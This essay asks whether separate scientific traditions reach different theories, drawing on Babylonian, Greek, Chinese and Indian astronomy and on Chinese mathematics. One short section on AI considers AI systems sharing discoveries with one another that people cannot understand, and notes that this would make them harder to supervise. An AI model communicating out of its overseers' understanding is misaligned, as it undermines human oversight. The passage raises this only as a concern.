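# Did culturally distinct scientific traditions reach different theories, and what that implies for AI cognition

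## What would count as reaching a different theory?

For most of recorded history, people in different parts of the world studied the sky, numbers and matter in traditions with their own textbooks, instruments and patrons. Chinese court astronomers kept the calendar for the emperor. Mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, put many of their results into Sanskrit verse. Astronomers in Persia and Syria reworked planetary models inherited from the Greeks. Soviet physicists worked for decades behind a largely closed border. Historians and philosophers ask whether such differences changed the theories people reached, or only how they reached them. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence.

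Two sciences can differ in several ways, some of which matter much more than others. For example, astronomers have described the motion of Venus in three very different ways.

Babylonian astronomers used a table of numbers to predict where Venus would appear. They knew that in eight years Venus goes through five cycles of appearing and disappearing, and returns to a point about 2.5° short of where it started among the stars. De Jong, who reconstructed their theory in 2019, shows how they could have calculated the average step from one appearance to the next. A slip of 2.5° every eight years adds up to a full circle after 144 such periods. By then Venus has made 144 × 8 − 1 = 1,151 circuits of the sky and 144 × 5 = 720 cycles. Dividing 1,151 × 360° by 720 gives an average step of 575.5°, or one full turn plus 215.5°. Adding 215.5° to the position of one appearance therefore predicts the position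 of the next. A finer version divided the zodiac, the band of sky through which the planets move, into zones with a different step in each. Its typical errors ranged from about 2° to about 7°, depending on the kind of appearance.

Greek astronomers modelled the motion of the planets with circles on circles. In the model of Claudius Ptolemy, who wrote around AD 150, Venus moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. Together the two motions make the planet speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards, as it appears to do in the sky.

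Under Isaac Newton's law of force, any two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses and in inverse proportion to the square of the distance between them (F = GMm/r²). Applied to the Sun and Venus, with a starting position and velocity, the law gives an elliptical orbit.

### Five kinds of difference

The three descriptions answer different questions. A Babylonian astronomer wanted the dates and places of a few events, such as the first evening on which Venus shows after sunset. Ptolemy wanted Venus's position on any night, and Newton wanted the force that keeps it in its orbit. Their data and methods also differed. Alexander Jones's *Omens, Observations, Orbits* describes a group of scholars in Babylon who recorded the sky night by night for about six hundred years. The Babylonian models were arithmetic, while Ptolemy used geometry and had far fewer dated observations.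 Newton had telescopic measurements and the beginnings of calculus.

Differences in prediction are the easiest to recognise. The Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* describes a famous example. Ptolemy placed Venus's epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, so the planet should never have shown more than a thin crescent. From 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope and saw it grow to a full disc. Ptolemy's model described the planet's path through the zodiac but was wrong about its phases. The Babylonian table gives no phases. Newton's law applies to much more than either. The physicist Richard Feynman's 1964 lecture *Seeking New Laws* points out that physicists had extended it from the planets to the Earth's own gravity and then to the galaxies.

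A formulation is one of several mathematical statements of a theory that give the same predictions. Newton's gravity has at least three. In one, a force acts across empty space. In another, a field fills space and acts on whatever is in it. A third replaces the force with a rule that selects a planet's path from all the paths it might have taken.

Even epicycles, or circles moving on circles, can be a formulation of an ellipse. Any motion that repeats after a time T is a sum of terms cₙe^(2πint/T), called a Fourier series, and each term describes a point that goes round a circle of radius |cₙ| n times per period. *Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022), a blog post, concludes from this that there is nothing very wrong with epicycles, though the ellipse is simpler to write down. With enough circles, and with the Sun in the right place among them, epicycles also reproduce the phases of Venus.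 The series is still less general than the law of force, because each planet needs its own fitted set of circles.

Theories can also differ in ontology, the set of things and properties that a theory uses to describe the world. The Babylonian tables have hardly any ontology, and Jones finds no attempt to explain them by a geometrical or physical picture. Ptolemy's theory contains circles and a resting Earth, and Newton's contains masses and forces. Two theories can differ in ontology and still make the same predictions. In the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, the Sun goes round a stationary Earth and the planets go round the Sun. It predicts the same phases of Venus as the system of Nicolaus Copernicus, in which the Earth moves, although Galileo took the phases as support for Copernicus. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where the available evidence fits two or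 more incompatible theories.

### Content and route

The content of a science is its predictions, laws, theorems and claims about what exists. The route is the questions, methods, notation, pictures and motives that led people to its results, and the order in which they reached them. A theory's formulation and ontology fall between the two, and philosophers disagree about how to classify them, because the same description can be read as a claim about what exists or as a helpful picture.

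Philosophers disagree about when two theories count as the same theory. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) reviews their answers. They often require that the two theories make the same predictions, and some require nothing more. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) connects this lenient view with positivism, which holds that a theory's meaning consists entirely of its observable consequences. A positivist would say that Tycho and Copernicus, so far as their systems predicted the same appearances, held the same theory in different words.

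*The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) sets a stricter standard, under which two formulations count as one theory only if a suitable translation connects them and they have the same interpretation, and so the same ontology. By this standard, electrodynamics is the same theory in French and in English, but Tycho's and Copernicus's systems are different theories. Gravity as a force across empty space and gravity as a field are probably different theories too, if one takes the field to be a real thing. In that case, even a difference of formulation is a difference of content.

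Feynman thought that no experiment could separate such theories but that the difference still mattered. In his 1965 Nobel lecture he called them "not psychologically identical", because each picture suggests different changes to someone looking for a new law. Much can depend on this, since even a small correction can require very different ideas. Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and to correct this Albert Einstein had to replace the ideas behind the law almost entirely. So two communities with equivalent formulations today could well hold different theories a generation later, at least for a while.

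### Inevitabilism and contingentism

In 1999 the philosopher Ian Hacking named the two main positions: inevitabilism, the view that any equally successful inquiry into the same subject would reach roughly our results, and contingentism, the view that an equally successful science could have reached substantially different ones. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), he asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results".

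The condition about success rules out many historical cases. The Babylonian table and Newton's law are very different theories of Venus, but nobody thinks they are equally successful, so an inevitabilist can dismiss the difference. It would be much harder to dismiss a disagreement between two mature sciences, meaning sciences with precise, well-tested and widely applicable theories, such as physics since Newton. Because of the word "implicitly", physicists who never asked about the phases of Venus would still have them, in Hacking's sense, if their laws implied them.

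Katherina Kinzel's survey of the debate, *State of the field*, reports a further condition from the philosopher Léna Soler. The results must differ irreducibly from ours, for instance by logically contradicting them or by relying on an incompatible ontology, so a difference in notation alone would not count.

Hacking invited readers to rate themselves from 1, for a strong inevitabilist, to 5, for a strong contingentist, and chose 2. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, rejects the scale. Martin argues that people disagree about which parts of science could have been otherwise, including its institutions, methods, interpretations and theories. Someone can believe that the methods could have been different but the theories could not. Hacking held a view of this kind. He thought that the questions scientists ask depend on history, but that the answers,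 once found, are more or less fixed.

### The independence problem

Agreement between two traditions supports inevitabilism only if neither learned from the other. The independence problem is that it is often hard to tell an independent discovery from a borrowed one.

In the essay *Other Histories, Other Biologies* (2017), the historian Gregory Radick asks whether a different past would have produced a different biology. He regards agreement between separate histories as a direct test of inevitabilism, but shows that the test easily goes wrong. His example, which Kinzel retells, is the rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900 by three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak. All three had known of Mendel's work at earlier stages of their research, so their rediscoveries were less independent than they appeared. It is also unclear whether they found the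 same theory, because their principles only partly resembled Mendel's conclusions.

The same problem arises with Venus. Once scholars had deciphered the cuneiform tablets, they could see that three observations in Ptolemy's book were close translations of Babylonian reports. According to Jones, papyri have since shown that nearly all of Babylonian mathematical astronomy reached Hellenistic and Roman Egypt. Much of this evidence lay buried for most of two thousand years, so a lack of documents is weak evidence for a lack of contact.

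The Maya of Central America make a cleaner comparison, because no one has shown any contact between them and the Babylonians. The Maya took the cycle of Venus to be 584 days. Feynman, in a lecture excerpted on the University of Oregon's *philosophy of mathematics* page, got that figure from the same eight-year pattern (365 × 8 / 5 = 584). The Babylonian numbers, 720 cycles in 1,151 years, give 583.9 days. But this is one number that anyone who counts the days for long enough will find, so the match is weak evidence about whether whole theories would agree.

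Contact between two traditions makes their agreement weaker evidence, because one may have copied the other. But if they still disagree after reading each other's books for a century, the contact makes their disagreement more interesting, if anything.

A natural experiment is a piece of history that happens to be set up roughly as an experimenter would choose. A good one for this question needs traditions that had little contact, studied the same subject matter and were comparably successful. If the subjects differ, both theories may be right about different things. If the success differs, one tradition may just be behind. The conditions can also be too strict, because people who ask the same questions with the same instruments and assumptions will get the same answers, as Hacking observed. The ratings in the table are rough, and a historian of any one case could dispute them.

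| Case | Little contact? | Same subject matter? | Comparable success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese astronomy and mathematics | Fairly good: limited contact with Greek and European work before about 1600 | Partly: the same sky and numbers, often different questions | Good in places before about 1600; not a mature science |
| Indian mathematics (Kerala) | Uncertain: older Greek influence on Indian astronomy, no proven exchange with Europe over the main results | Good | Partly: some of the same results, without a general calculus |
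| Islamic astronomy | Poor: Ptolemy's book was the common starting point for Islamic and European astronomers | Good | Good until the sixteenth century |
| Soviet physics | Poor: the same training and literature, with barriers that came later and leaked | Good | Good: the only mature science of the four |

No case does well on all three conditions. Science has matured only once, with plenty of contact between traditions, and the traditions with the least contact did their work before then. Japan adds less evidence than one might hope because its mathematicians started from Chinese books.

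### Why the question now comes up about AI

AI systems now take part in a growing range of research, and nobody raised them in a human culture. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has described advanced AI as an "alien mind", but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that "alien" has several meanings. One use is the "alien space of science", a set of research directions that make sense but that existing communities are unlikely to come up with. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) proposes that scientists may lack the concepts, intuitions or combinations of methods to recognise them. Such research would ask different questions from ours, but people could still read and test the answers. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests more boldly that an alien civilisation with a different cognitive architecture might have a science that makes the same predictions as ours in a form we would not recognise.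 This difference of formulation, and perhaps of ontology, raises the greatest practical worry. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility of discoveries based on new mathematics that AI systems could share with one another but could not explain to people. Models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise, and it is harder to find out where they fail.

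## Did Chinese astronomers describe a different sky from the Greeks?

Astronomers in imperial China worked for the emperor, who issued an almanac every year with the dates of new moons, eclipses, and lucky and unlucky days. They computed it with a *li*, a set of constants and step-by-step rules for the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets. *Assessing the accuracy of ancient eclipse predictions* (Mumford, 2018) explains that they wrote a new li every fifty years or so, either because the old one's predictions had become less accurate or because a new dynasty wanted to strengthen its claim to rule. Solar eclipses mattered most, because people could take an unpredicted one as a sign that the emperor had lost the Mandate of Heaven, the right to govern.

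Two of the most important systems were the Dayan li, which the monk Yixing wrote for the Tang court in the 720s, and the Shoushi li of 1280, which Guo Shoujing and other officials wrote for Kublai Khan, the Mongol founder of the Yuan dynasty.

### From periods to predictions

A li started from periods. Eclipses happen only near the nodes, the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, so predicting them requires knowing how long the Moon takes to return to a node. The Shoushi li put this at 27.212224 days, within about a quarter of a second of the modern value. This precision did not require fine instruments, because Chinese annals recorded eclipses from as early as the eighth century BC, about 25,000 returns before the Shoushi li. Mumford calculates that one old eclipse timed to within two hours would have been enough.

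Periods give only intervals, so each system also needed a starting point, or epoch. Before 1281, astronomers generally chose a midnight in the remote past when they assumed a new moon had coincided with the winter solstice and a grand cycle had begun. They calculated this moment rather than finding it in old records, according to *Shàngyuán System in Ancient Chinese Astronomical Systems*. Fujii reports in *宣明暦の積年と暦元について* that the epoch of the Xuanming li of 822 lay 7,070,138 years in the past. The Shoushi li of 1281 had no grand cycle and counted from the winter solstice of 1280, which astronomers had measured.

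Chinese astronomers timed solstices by the noon shadow of an upright pole, or gnomon. The shadow is longest at the winter solstice, but its length hardly changes from day to day around then, so the exact moment is hard to identify. *太陰太陽暦の数学* ("The Mathematics of the Lunisolar Calendar"; Shinkai, 2026) describes how the fifth-century astronomer Zu Chongzhi got round this. He measured the shadow twice before the solstice and once after it, then calculated when, between the first two measurements, the shadow had been the same length as in the third. The solstice lay halfway between the two moments of equal shadow. Guo used a gnomon 40 Chinese feet high instead of the usual 8.

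From the periods and the epoch one can calculate where the Sun and Moon would be if they moved steadily. Since they do not, the next step was a correction. Astronomers found its size for certain dates and filled in the days between by interpolation. Liu Zhuo used a quadratic rule for this in about 600. Suppose the correction grows by Δ₁ over the first n days and by Δ₂ over the next n. Then after x days it has grown by

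(x/n)Δ₁ + ½(x/n)(1 − x/n)(Δ₁ − Δ₂).

The first term is a straight line, and the second bends the line towards the following interval. Yixing extended the rule to unequal intervals, and the Shoushi li used cubics.

The planets needed a different treatment because they sometimes stop and move backwards among the stars. Chinese astronomers listed the stages of each planet's cycle. *Incommensurability Between Western Geometrical and Chinese Numerico-algebraic Astronomy* (Nakayama, 2009) reproduces the Shoushi li's table for Jupiter, which gives distances in *du*. One du is the distance the Sun covers in a day at its average speed. A full circle is 365.2425 du, so one du is about 0.986°. Jupiter begins its cycle hidden in the Sun's glare and moves 3.86 du in 16.86 days. In the next four stages, of 28 days each, it covers 6.11, 5.51, 4.31 and 1.91 du. It then stands still for 24 days and moves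 back 4.88 du in 46.58 days. The second half of the cycle runs through the same stages in reverse. The whole cycle takes 398.88 days, with a net advance of 33.64 du.

In Ptolemy's system, Jupiter moves backward whenever it passes along the near side of its epicycle. This motion follows from the geometry, though the system needed further devices, including the much-criticised equant. The Chinese table contains no explanation for the backward motion.

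Babylonian astronomers also did without circles. *Mathematical Methods in Ancient Astronomy* (Neugebauer 1948) describes two schemes they used side by side for the Sun. In System A, the Sun has one constant speed over part of the zodiac and another over the rest. In System B, its speed rises and falls by equal steps, so its graph is a zigzag. System A seems less natural because the Sun's speed jumps, but it makes the arithmetic of the Moon much easier. Neugebauer thought that Babylonian and Greek astronomers both aimed to compute positions for any moment, and that the Greeks had added an intermediate step, the geometrical model. So arithmetical astronomy is not unique to China, and the Greeks' use of circles may need the most explanation.

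### One Sun, two calculations

The Sun's uneven motion is a good place to compare the two approaches, because both give a single number for each day. The authors of the Shoushi li assumed that the Sun moves fastest at the winter solstice, which was very nearly true in 1280. They found that it covers the quarter-circle from there to the spring equinox, 91.31 du, in 88.91 days. At its average speed it would have covered only 88.91 du, so by the equinox it is 2.40 du ahead. Shinkai gives the cubic for its lead after x days, which in whole numbers is

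(5133200x − 24600x² − 31x³) / 10⁸ du.

This gives the Sun a lead of 1.31 du on day 30, 2.13 du on day 60 and 2.40 du, or 2.37°, at the equinox. The Sun then takes 93.71 days to cover the next quarter and loses its lead.

Ptolemy had the Sun move at a constant speed round a circle, with the Earth away from the centre. He took spring to last 94½ days and summer 92½, so the Sun spent 187 days, more than half the year, in the half of the sky from the spring equinox to the autumn equinox. At a constant speed, it must cover more than half of its circle in that time, so the centre lies to that side of the Earth. Ptolemy calculated from the two season lengths that the Earth was off-centre by 1/24 of the circle's radius. The greatest correction to the Sun's mean position is then about 2°23′, the angle whose sine is 1/24.

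*Possible Reforms of the Tibetan Lunisolar Calendar* (2026) gives a formula for the true values that accounts for the slow change in the Earth's orbit. The table shows how far the Sun is ahead of its average position, counted in each case from the moment when it moves fastest.

| Days since fastest motion | Shoushi li cubic | Ptolemy's circle | Modern formula, for 1280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.29° | 1.22° | 0.98° |
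| 60 | 2.10° | 2.09° | 1.69° |
| 88.91 | 2.37° | 2.39° | 1.95° |

The cubic and the circle agree far better with each other than with the Sun's actual motion. In Ptolemy's day the true maximum was about 2.00°, so his value was about 19 per cent too large and the Chinese value about 21 per cent. Mumford, who found a similar error among Indian astronomers, suspects that the atmosphere caused these errors. It bends sunlight, which keeps the Sun visible when it is slightly below the horizon and so lengthens the day. Anyone who looks for the date when day and night are equal will therefore put the spring equinox too early and the autumn equinox too late. The winter half of the year then seems too short and the Sun's winter speed too high. If Mumford is right, Greek, Chinese and Indian astronomers could have made the same mistake independently.

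The two methods differ more in what they imply about the Sun's distance. According to Neugebauer, an off-centre circle gives nearly the same directions as Johannes Kepler's ellipse if the Earth is twice as far from the centre as in the ellipse. But Ptolemy's circle exaggerates the change in distance, making the Sun about 9 per cent farther away at its farthest than at its nearest, when the real difference was about 3.5 per cent. The Chinese cubic implies nothing about distance, so Ptolemy's theory had more content, some of it false.

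Nakayama goes further and suggests that the two approaches may be fundamentally incommensurable, meaning that the concepts of one do not translate into the other. The evidence is a column of the Jupiter table called "limit degrees". Nakayama and the historian Yabuuti Kiyosi tried for nearly forty years to find its geometrical meaning. The historian Qu Anjing built a geometrical model, but it did not yield the numbers in the column. Nakayama finally found the answer in a commentary by the Japanese mathematician Takebe Katahiro (1664–1739). A running total of the column tells the user where to look up the correction for the Sun's uneven motion, and no circle is involved. This is a good reason not to assume that Chinese astronomers used circles without saying so. It is weaker evidence for incommensurability, because Takebe's explanation makes sense to modern readers once they stop looking for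 a circle.

### How good were the predictions?

Mumford tested the Shoushi li's eclipse rules by turning them into computer code. The program generated 20,000 random arrangements of the Sun, Moon and nodes, and compared the Chinese prediction for each with a modern one. The Chinese rules clearly predicted an eclipse in 2,257 cases. In 185 of these, about 8 per cent, no eclipse would have occurred. The rules missed only 14 clear eclipses, and their timing was typically off by about half an hour. Mumford remarks that a false alarm was much safer for the authors than a missed eclipse, and they had set their limits a little too wide.

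Mumford also reports a similar test of an Indian work, the *Tantrasangraha*, which Nilakantha wrote in Kerala in 1501. Its methods rest on explicit geometrical models. It did better, with 5 per cent false alarms, no clear eclipses missed and a typical timing error of just under 15 minutes. This suggests that geometry helped, though it also led Indian astronomers into errors of their own. They assumed that the Sun, Moon and planets all travel at the same speed through space, which put the Sun far too close to the Earth. They also kept a traditional figure of 4.5° for the tilt of the Moon's orbit, when the correct figure at eclipses is about 5.3°. Nilakantha wrote two centuries after Guo, so method was not the only difference between them. Mumford had not yet run the same test on Ptolemy.

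The Shoushi li was also accurate for the Moon's phases. *Chinese syzygy calculation established in the 13th century* (1998) puts the mean error in its times of new and full moon at under 21 minutes.

Predictions for the planets were much less accurate. *《大衍历》行星算法及精度分析* (Lü and Tang 2023) simulates 35 years of planetary predictions from the Dayan li. The largest errors were 3.93° for Jupiter, 7.99° for Saturn, 18.52° for Venus, 32.5° for Mercury and 36.96° for Mars. These are worst cases, but an error as large as the one for Mars would put the planet in the wrong constellation. Lü and Tang trace the errors mainly to the tables of corrections, the assumed positions of the planets' perihelia (their closest points to the Sun) and the predicted dates on which each planet passes the Sun. Five and a half centuries later, most of the planetary methods in the Shoushi li were still copied from a predecessor.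 Nakayama explains that the planets mattered less to Chinese astronomers, whose main task was to make the calendar and check it against eclipses.

According to Shinkai, the same priorities kept Chinese astronomers from discovering evection, an irregularity in the Moon's motion that shows up at half moon. In Ptolemy's theory, the Moon can stray about 5° from its average position at new and full moon, but more than 7½° at half moon. Chinese astronomers concentrated on new and full moons, which fix the months and are when eclipses occur. In this case, the questions they asked changed the content of their science only by leaving an effect out of it.

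### A flat Earth under a round sky

Chinese scholars did argue about the shape of the world. In the older view, called the umbrella heaven, the sky turned like a canopy above a flat Earth. Its supporters estimated the Sun's height from a rule that the noon shadow of an 8-foot gnomon changes by one inch for every thousand li travelled north or south. (This li is a distance of roughly half a kilometre, and a different word from the li that means an astronomical system.) A Chinese foot has ten inches, so the gnomon was 80 inches high. By similar triangles, the Sun must then be 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 li up.

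Around the start of the first century AD, the scholar Huan Tan objected that the umbrella model could not account for equal days and nights at the equinoxes. Astronomers increasingly preferred the spherical heaven, in which the sky is a rotating globe with the Earth inside it, though most still thought the Earth was flat. They based their armillary spheres, nested metal rings that represent the circles of the sky, on this model.

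In 724 Yixing led a survey that undermined the shadow rule. Observers measured the noon shadow at about twenty places from north to south. Mumford credits Yixing with discovering that distance along the ground is proportional to the change in the Sun's angle above the horizon, not to the change in the shadow's length. A round Earth and a distant Sun would produce this relationship. But no surviving Chinese text from before the Jesuits arrived in the late sixteenth century gives an estimate of the Earth's size.

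Belief in a flat Earth also caused practical errors outside astronomy, in mapmaking. A stone map of 1136 covers the land from Hanoi to Inner Mongolia with a square grid whose lines are meant to be 100 li apart everywhere. On a round Earth, two north–south lines 100 li apart at the southern edge would be only 77 li apart at the northern edge. Mumford found that north–south lines on the map are off by dozens of degrees in places, though anyone with a compass or a view of the pole star could have laid them out correctly.

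From the Earth's surface, the Moon appears up to a degree lower in the sky than it would from the Earth's centre. This shift, called parallax, is up to about twice the Moon's width, so it can determine whether an observer sees a solar eclipse. Indian astronomers calculated it from a round Earth of known size and a Moon at a known distance. The Shoushi li gives a fairly good rule for parallax but no geometry. Mumford conjectures that the families who staffed the Bureau of Astronomy knew the Earth was round and passed this down in secret, because no one could openly contradict the tradition of a flat Earth.

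There is no direct evidence for the secret, and the rule's constants give some reason to doubt it. One of the main constants is 6.07°, where the geometry gives about 6.2° for Beijing, but another is 4.40°, where the geometry gives 3.23°. Someone with the right model would probably have got closer on both. The constants fit at least as well with a rule that astronomers had adjusted to their eclipse records. Zhang Zixin had noticed the effect in about 550, after thirty years of observation.

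### Foreign astronomers at court

Chinese astronomers had plenty of opportunities to learn geometrical astronomy. Several Indian astronomers came to the Tang capital in the seventh century. Gautama Siddhartha, born in China to one of their families, translated Indian works and in 718 composed the Jiuzhi li from them. The emperor did not adopt it, but Mumford guesses that the Indian work strongly influenced the Dayan li, which Yixing finished about ten years later. In the thirteenth century Kublai Khan ordered new calendars from a Muslim group and a Chinese group of astronomers, and chose the Chinese calendar. The Ming dynasty that followed also had a Muslim system, which scholars compiled in Chinese early in the dynasty.

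It is unclear what Chinese astronomers took from these visitors or from earlier ones. A table for the Sun's uneven motion first appears in a Chinese system in 600. Tang and Qu (2018), in *A Comparison of Chinese and Indian Solar Theories*, report that some scholars regard the theory behind it as an independent Chinese achievement, while others suspect it goes back to Babylon.

Shared errors may help show whether one tradition borrowed from another. In *Medieval Eclipse Prediction*, Shah (2015) found that, for observers at northern latitudes, Nilakantha's false alarms fell more often to the south of the Sun's path, and that Chinese predictions had a very similar bias. If both groups had simply been cautious, one would expect too many predicted eclipses but not this particular pattern, so the shared bias is stronger evidence of borrowing than overprediction alone. However, both groups could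 also have simplified the same difficult calculation in the same way.

The best case for an independent discovery is precession, the slow drift of the equinoxes and solstices against the stars. Hipparchus found it in Greece in the second century BC and put it at one degree in 100 years. Yu Xi found it in China in about AD 340 and put it at one degree in 50 years. The modern value is one degree in about 72 years. According to Shinkai, historians regard the discoveries as independent because the values differ. The two traditions also described the same change differently. Greek astronomers said the stars were moving east, while Chinese astronomers said the Sun's place at the winter solstice was moving west.

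China also had more than one astronomical tradition. *Mercury and the Case for Plural Planetary Traditions in Early Imperial China* (Morgan 2016) compares the li with *tianwen*, the observation of the sky and the reading of omens. In tianwen books, Mercury should appear in the middle month of each season. In a li, Mercury has a cycle of about 116 days. Three such cycles fall about 17½ days short of a year, so Mercury's appearances cannot keep to the same months. In 729 Gautama called the older tianwen scheme absurd. Morgan argues that the scheme was meant to set a norm, not to make a forecast, and that departures from the norm were omens. People used both schemes for centuries.

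Because there was so much contact, the disagreement over geometry is more informative than the agreements. For about nine hundred years, Chinese astronomers worked near people who used circles and a round Earth, but the official systems kept to arithmetic. Mumford blames a tenacious tradition that kept foreign ideas out. But arithmetic worked well for the Sun and Moon, which would have given officials little reason to change.

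### What the contests selected

The Chinese practice of testing rival systems against the sky dates back at least to the 70s BC, when Han officials were comparing calendars with observations. In AD 179 two systems predicted a lunar eclipse differently, but bad weather kept observers from checking which was right.

In June 1629 the Ming court compared three forecasts of a solar eclipse. One came from the Datong li, a lightly revised version of the Shoushi li, and another from the Muslim system. Xu Guangqi, a senior official who had become a Christian, made the third with European methods, and it came closest. The emperor then put Xu in charge of a reform. Shi's *Nikolaus Smogulecki and Xue Fengzuo's Tianbu Zhenyuan* describes how the Jesuits Johann Schreck, Adam Schall and Giacomo Rho built a new system for it between 1629 and 1644. Wei Wenkui, an astronomer who opposed the Western methods,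 devised a rival system.

The Jesuits owed their success to politics as well as to their predictions. *Adapting and accepting the European astronomical system* describes mistakes in eclipse calculations made with the Western methods, and many obstacles to the methods' acceptance. The Datong li was still the official system when the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Schall offered the new system to the Manchu conquerors, who founded the Qing dynasty and adopted it for 1645. Nakayama thinks that the old system was already more precise than anyone needed, and that the Jesuits replaced it because they had supported the Manchus. Politics could also undo the change, and the Datong li returned for the calendars of 1667 to 1669. *Ferdinand Verbiest and the 'Muslim astronomical system' of Wu Mingxuan, 1669* (Cullen and Jami 2023) covers a dispute in 1669 between a Jesuit and a defender of the Muslim system.

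Still, all the parties could agree on what counted as a good eclipse forecast. That matters for inevitabilism because it means people who think in very different ways can at least judge one another's results. But an eclipse contest compares whole systems. Officials who chose a system for its better eclipse times also got its round Earth and its geometrical theory of the planets, neither of which the forecasts had tested separately.

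An accurate forecast can even depend on a mistake. *Lunar Conjunction Calculation in the Ming Dynasty* (2019) examines how astronomers calculated the time of new moon. They first found how far the Moon still had to go to catch up with the Sun. This gap should be divided by the difference between the two speeds, since the Sun is moving too, but the Shoushi li uses only the Moon's speed. The official history of the Ming gives the better formula, but with the same tables it produces less accurate times, probably because astronomers had fitted the corrections in those tables to the faulty formula. The times of 56 new moons in six surviving Ming calendars all match the faulty formula.

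A contest of this kind also could not settle the choice between Tycho's system, which the Jesuits had used, and Copernicus's, because both predict the same appearances. In 1653 another Jesuit, Nikolaus Smogulecki, and his student Xue Fengzuo compiled a rival book from the tables of Philippe van Lansberge, a committed Copernican. Shi shows that they disguised the model by putting the Earth at the centre of each planet's diagram. The diagrams still included a separate circle for the Sun and the Earth, which makes sense only if the Earth moves. A reader could calculate with the tables without learning that Lansberge was a Copernican.

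According to Hashimoto's *楕圓法の展開*, the next official system, in use from 1726, was also built on Tycho's. The tables that replaced it in 1742 used Kepler's ellipses for the Sun and Moon. Shi's *《历象考成后编》中的中心差求法及其日月理论的总体精度* (2003) traces how the compilers solved Kepler's equation to find the Sun's correction. They kept the Earth at rest and let the Sun travel round the ellipse, which gives the same direction to the Sun on every day of the year as letting the Earth travel round the Sun.

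## Did mathematicians in China, Japan and Kerala find the same mathematics as Europe?

Astronomers in different places could use different models of the Sun because several models fitted the sky about equally well. Mathematics leaves less room for this, since two people who solve the same equations correctly will get the same numbers. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence about science in general. More useful questions are which problems each tradition took up, what its members accepted as a reason to believe an answer, and whether the traditions ever reached opposite conclusions.

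### Equations on a counting board

The *Nine Chapters on Mathematical Procedures* is a Chinese collection of problems and methods from about two thousand years ago. Its eighth chapter teaches fangcheng, a way of finding several unknown numbers at once. The first problem there concerns three grades of grain. Three sheaves of the top grade, two of the medium and one of the low yield 39 *dou*, a measure of volume. Two more mixtures yield 34 and 26. If x, y and z are the yields of one sheaf of each grade, then

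3x + 2y + z = 39, 2x + 3y + z = 34, x + 2y + 3z = 26.

Chinese mathematicians laid out these numbers with short rods on a board, one column for each equation. As Grcar explains in *Mathematicians of Gaussian Elimination*, they then combined the columns in pairs to remove one unknown at a time. Three times the second column minus twice the first leaves 5y + z = 24. Three times the third column minus the first leaves 4y + 8z = 39. Five times the second result minus four times the first result leaves 36z = 99. A sheaf of the low grade therefore yields 2¾ dou, and working backwards gives 4¼ for the medium grade and 9¼ for the top. According to Retrospect Journal's *Fangcheng Procedure in the Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Arts Revisited*, they avoided fractions until the final step when working backwards, which here means finding 36y = 153 and 36x = 333 before dividing by 36.

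Students now learn this method as Gaussian elimination, although even in Europe it was in use long before Carl Friedrich Gauss. In 1560 the French mathematician Jean Borrel solved 3A + B + C = 42, A + 4B + C = 32 and A + B + 5C = 40. He used the same double multiplication to reach 11B + 2C = 54, then 2B + 14C = 78, and finally 150C = 750. Such problems were rare in European books, appearing in only four of 107 algebras printed between 1550 and 1660. Newton noticed the gap in about 1670 and wrote a general rule to fill it. In 1810 Gauss added a compact scheme that halved the work of solving the equations that arise in fitting measurements.

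Grcar treats the European method as independent of the Chinese one. European algebra came from Arabic books, which do not seem to have gone beyond a few special cases already in the Greek Diophantus. Borrel's steps probably match the Chinese ones closely because of the problem itself, since anyone who wants to cancel an unknown without fractions has to multiply both equations until the leading numbers agree.

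Subtracting columns soon produces numbers below zero. In another problem from the same chapter, someone sells two cattle and five sheep, buys thirteen pigs and has 1,000 coins left. A different deal leaves the trader 600 coins short, so its column ends in −600. Chinese mathematicians used red rods for positive numbers and black rods for negative ones. In India, Brahmagupta gave rules for adding and multiplying negative numbers in 628. Ramasubramanian and Srinivas translate these rules in *Development of Calculus in India*. Diophantus called an equation equivalent to 4x + 20 = 4 absurd because its solution is negative. European mathematicians later used negative numbers while distrusting them, and William Frend published an algebra textbook in 1796 that rejected them altogether.

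To find the remote epochs of their calendars, Chinese astronomers had to work back from how far each cycle had run. A puzzle from an early textbook has the same form: find a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. Of these three divisors, 70 leaves a remainder only with 3, 21 only with 5, and 15 only with 7, and each remainder is 1. So 2 × 70 + 3 × 21 + 2 × 15 = 233 works, and subtracting 105 twice gives the smallest answer, 23. Qin Jiushao published a general method, now called the Chinese remainder theorem, in 1247. Qu's *Why Mathematics in Ancient China?* connects this method with the search for epochs. Indian astronomers had solved similar problems since about 500, and Gauss gave a general treatment in 1801.

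Mathematicians in thirteenth-century China could also find the root of an equation one digit at a time. For example, the solution of x² + 4x = 50 lies between 5 and 6. Writing x = 5 + y turns the equation into y² + 14y = 5, so y lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Writing y = 0.3 + z gives z² + 14.6z = 0.71, and the next digit is 4, so x begins 5.34. The method works for higher powers too. European textbooks name it after Paolo Ruffini and William Horner, who published it in the early nineteenth century.

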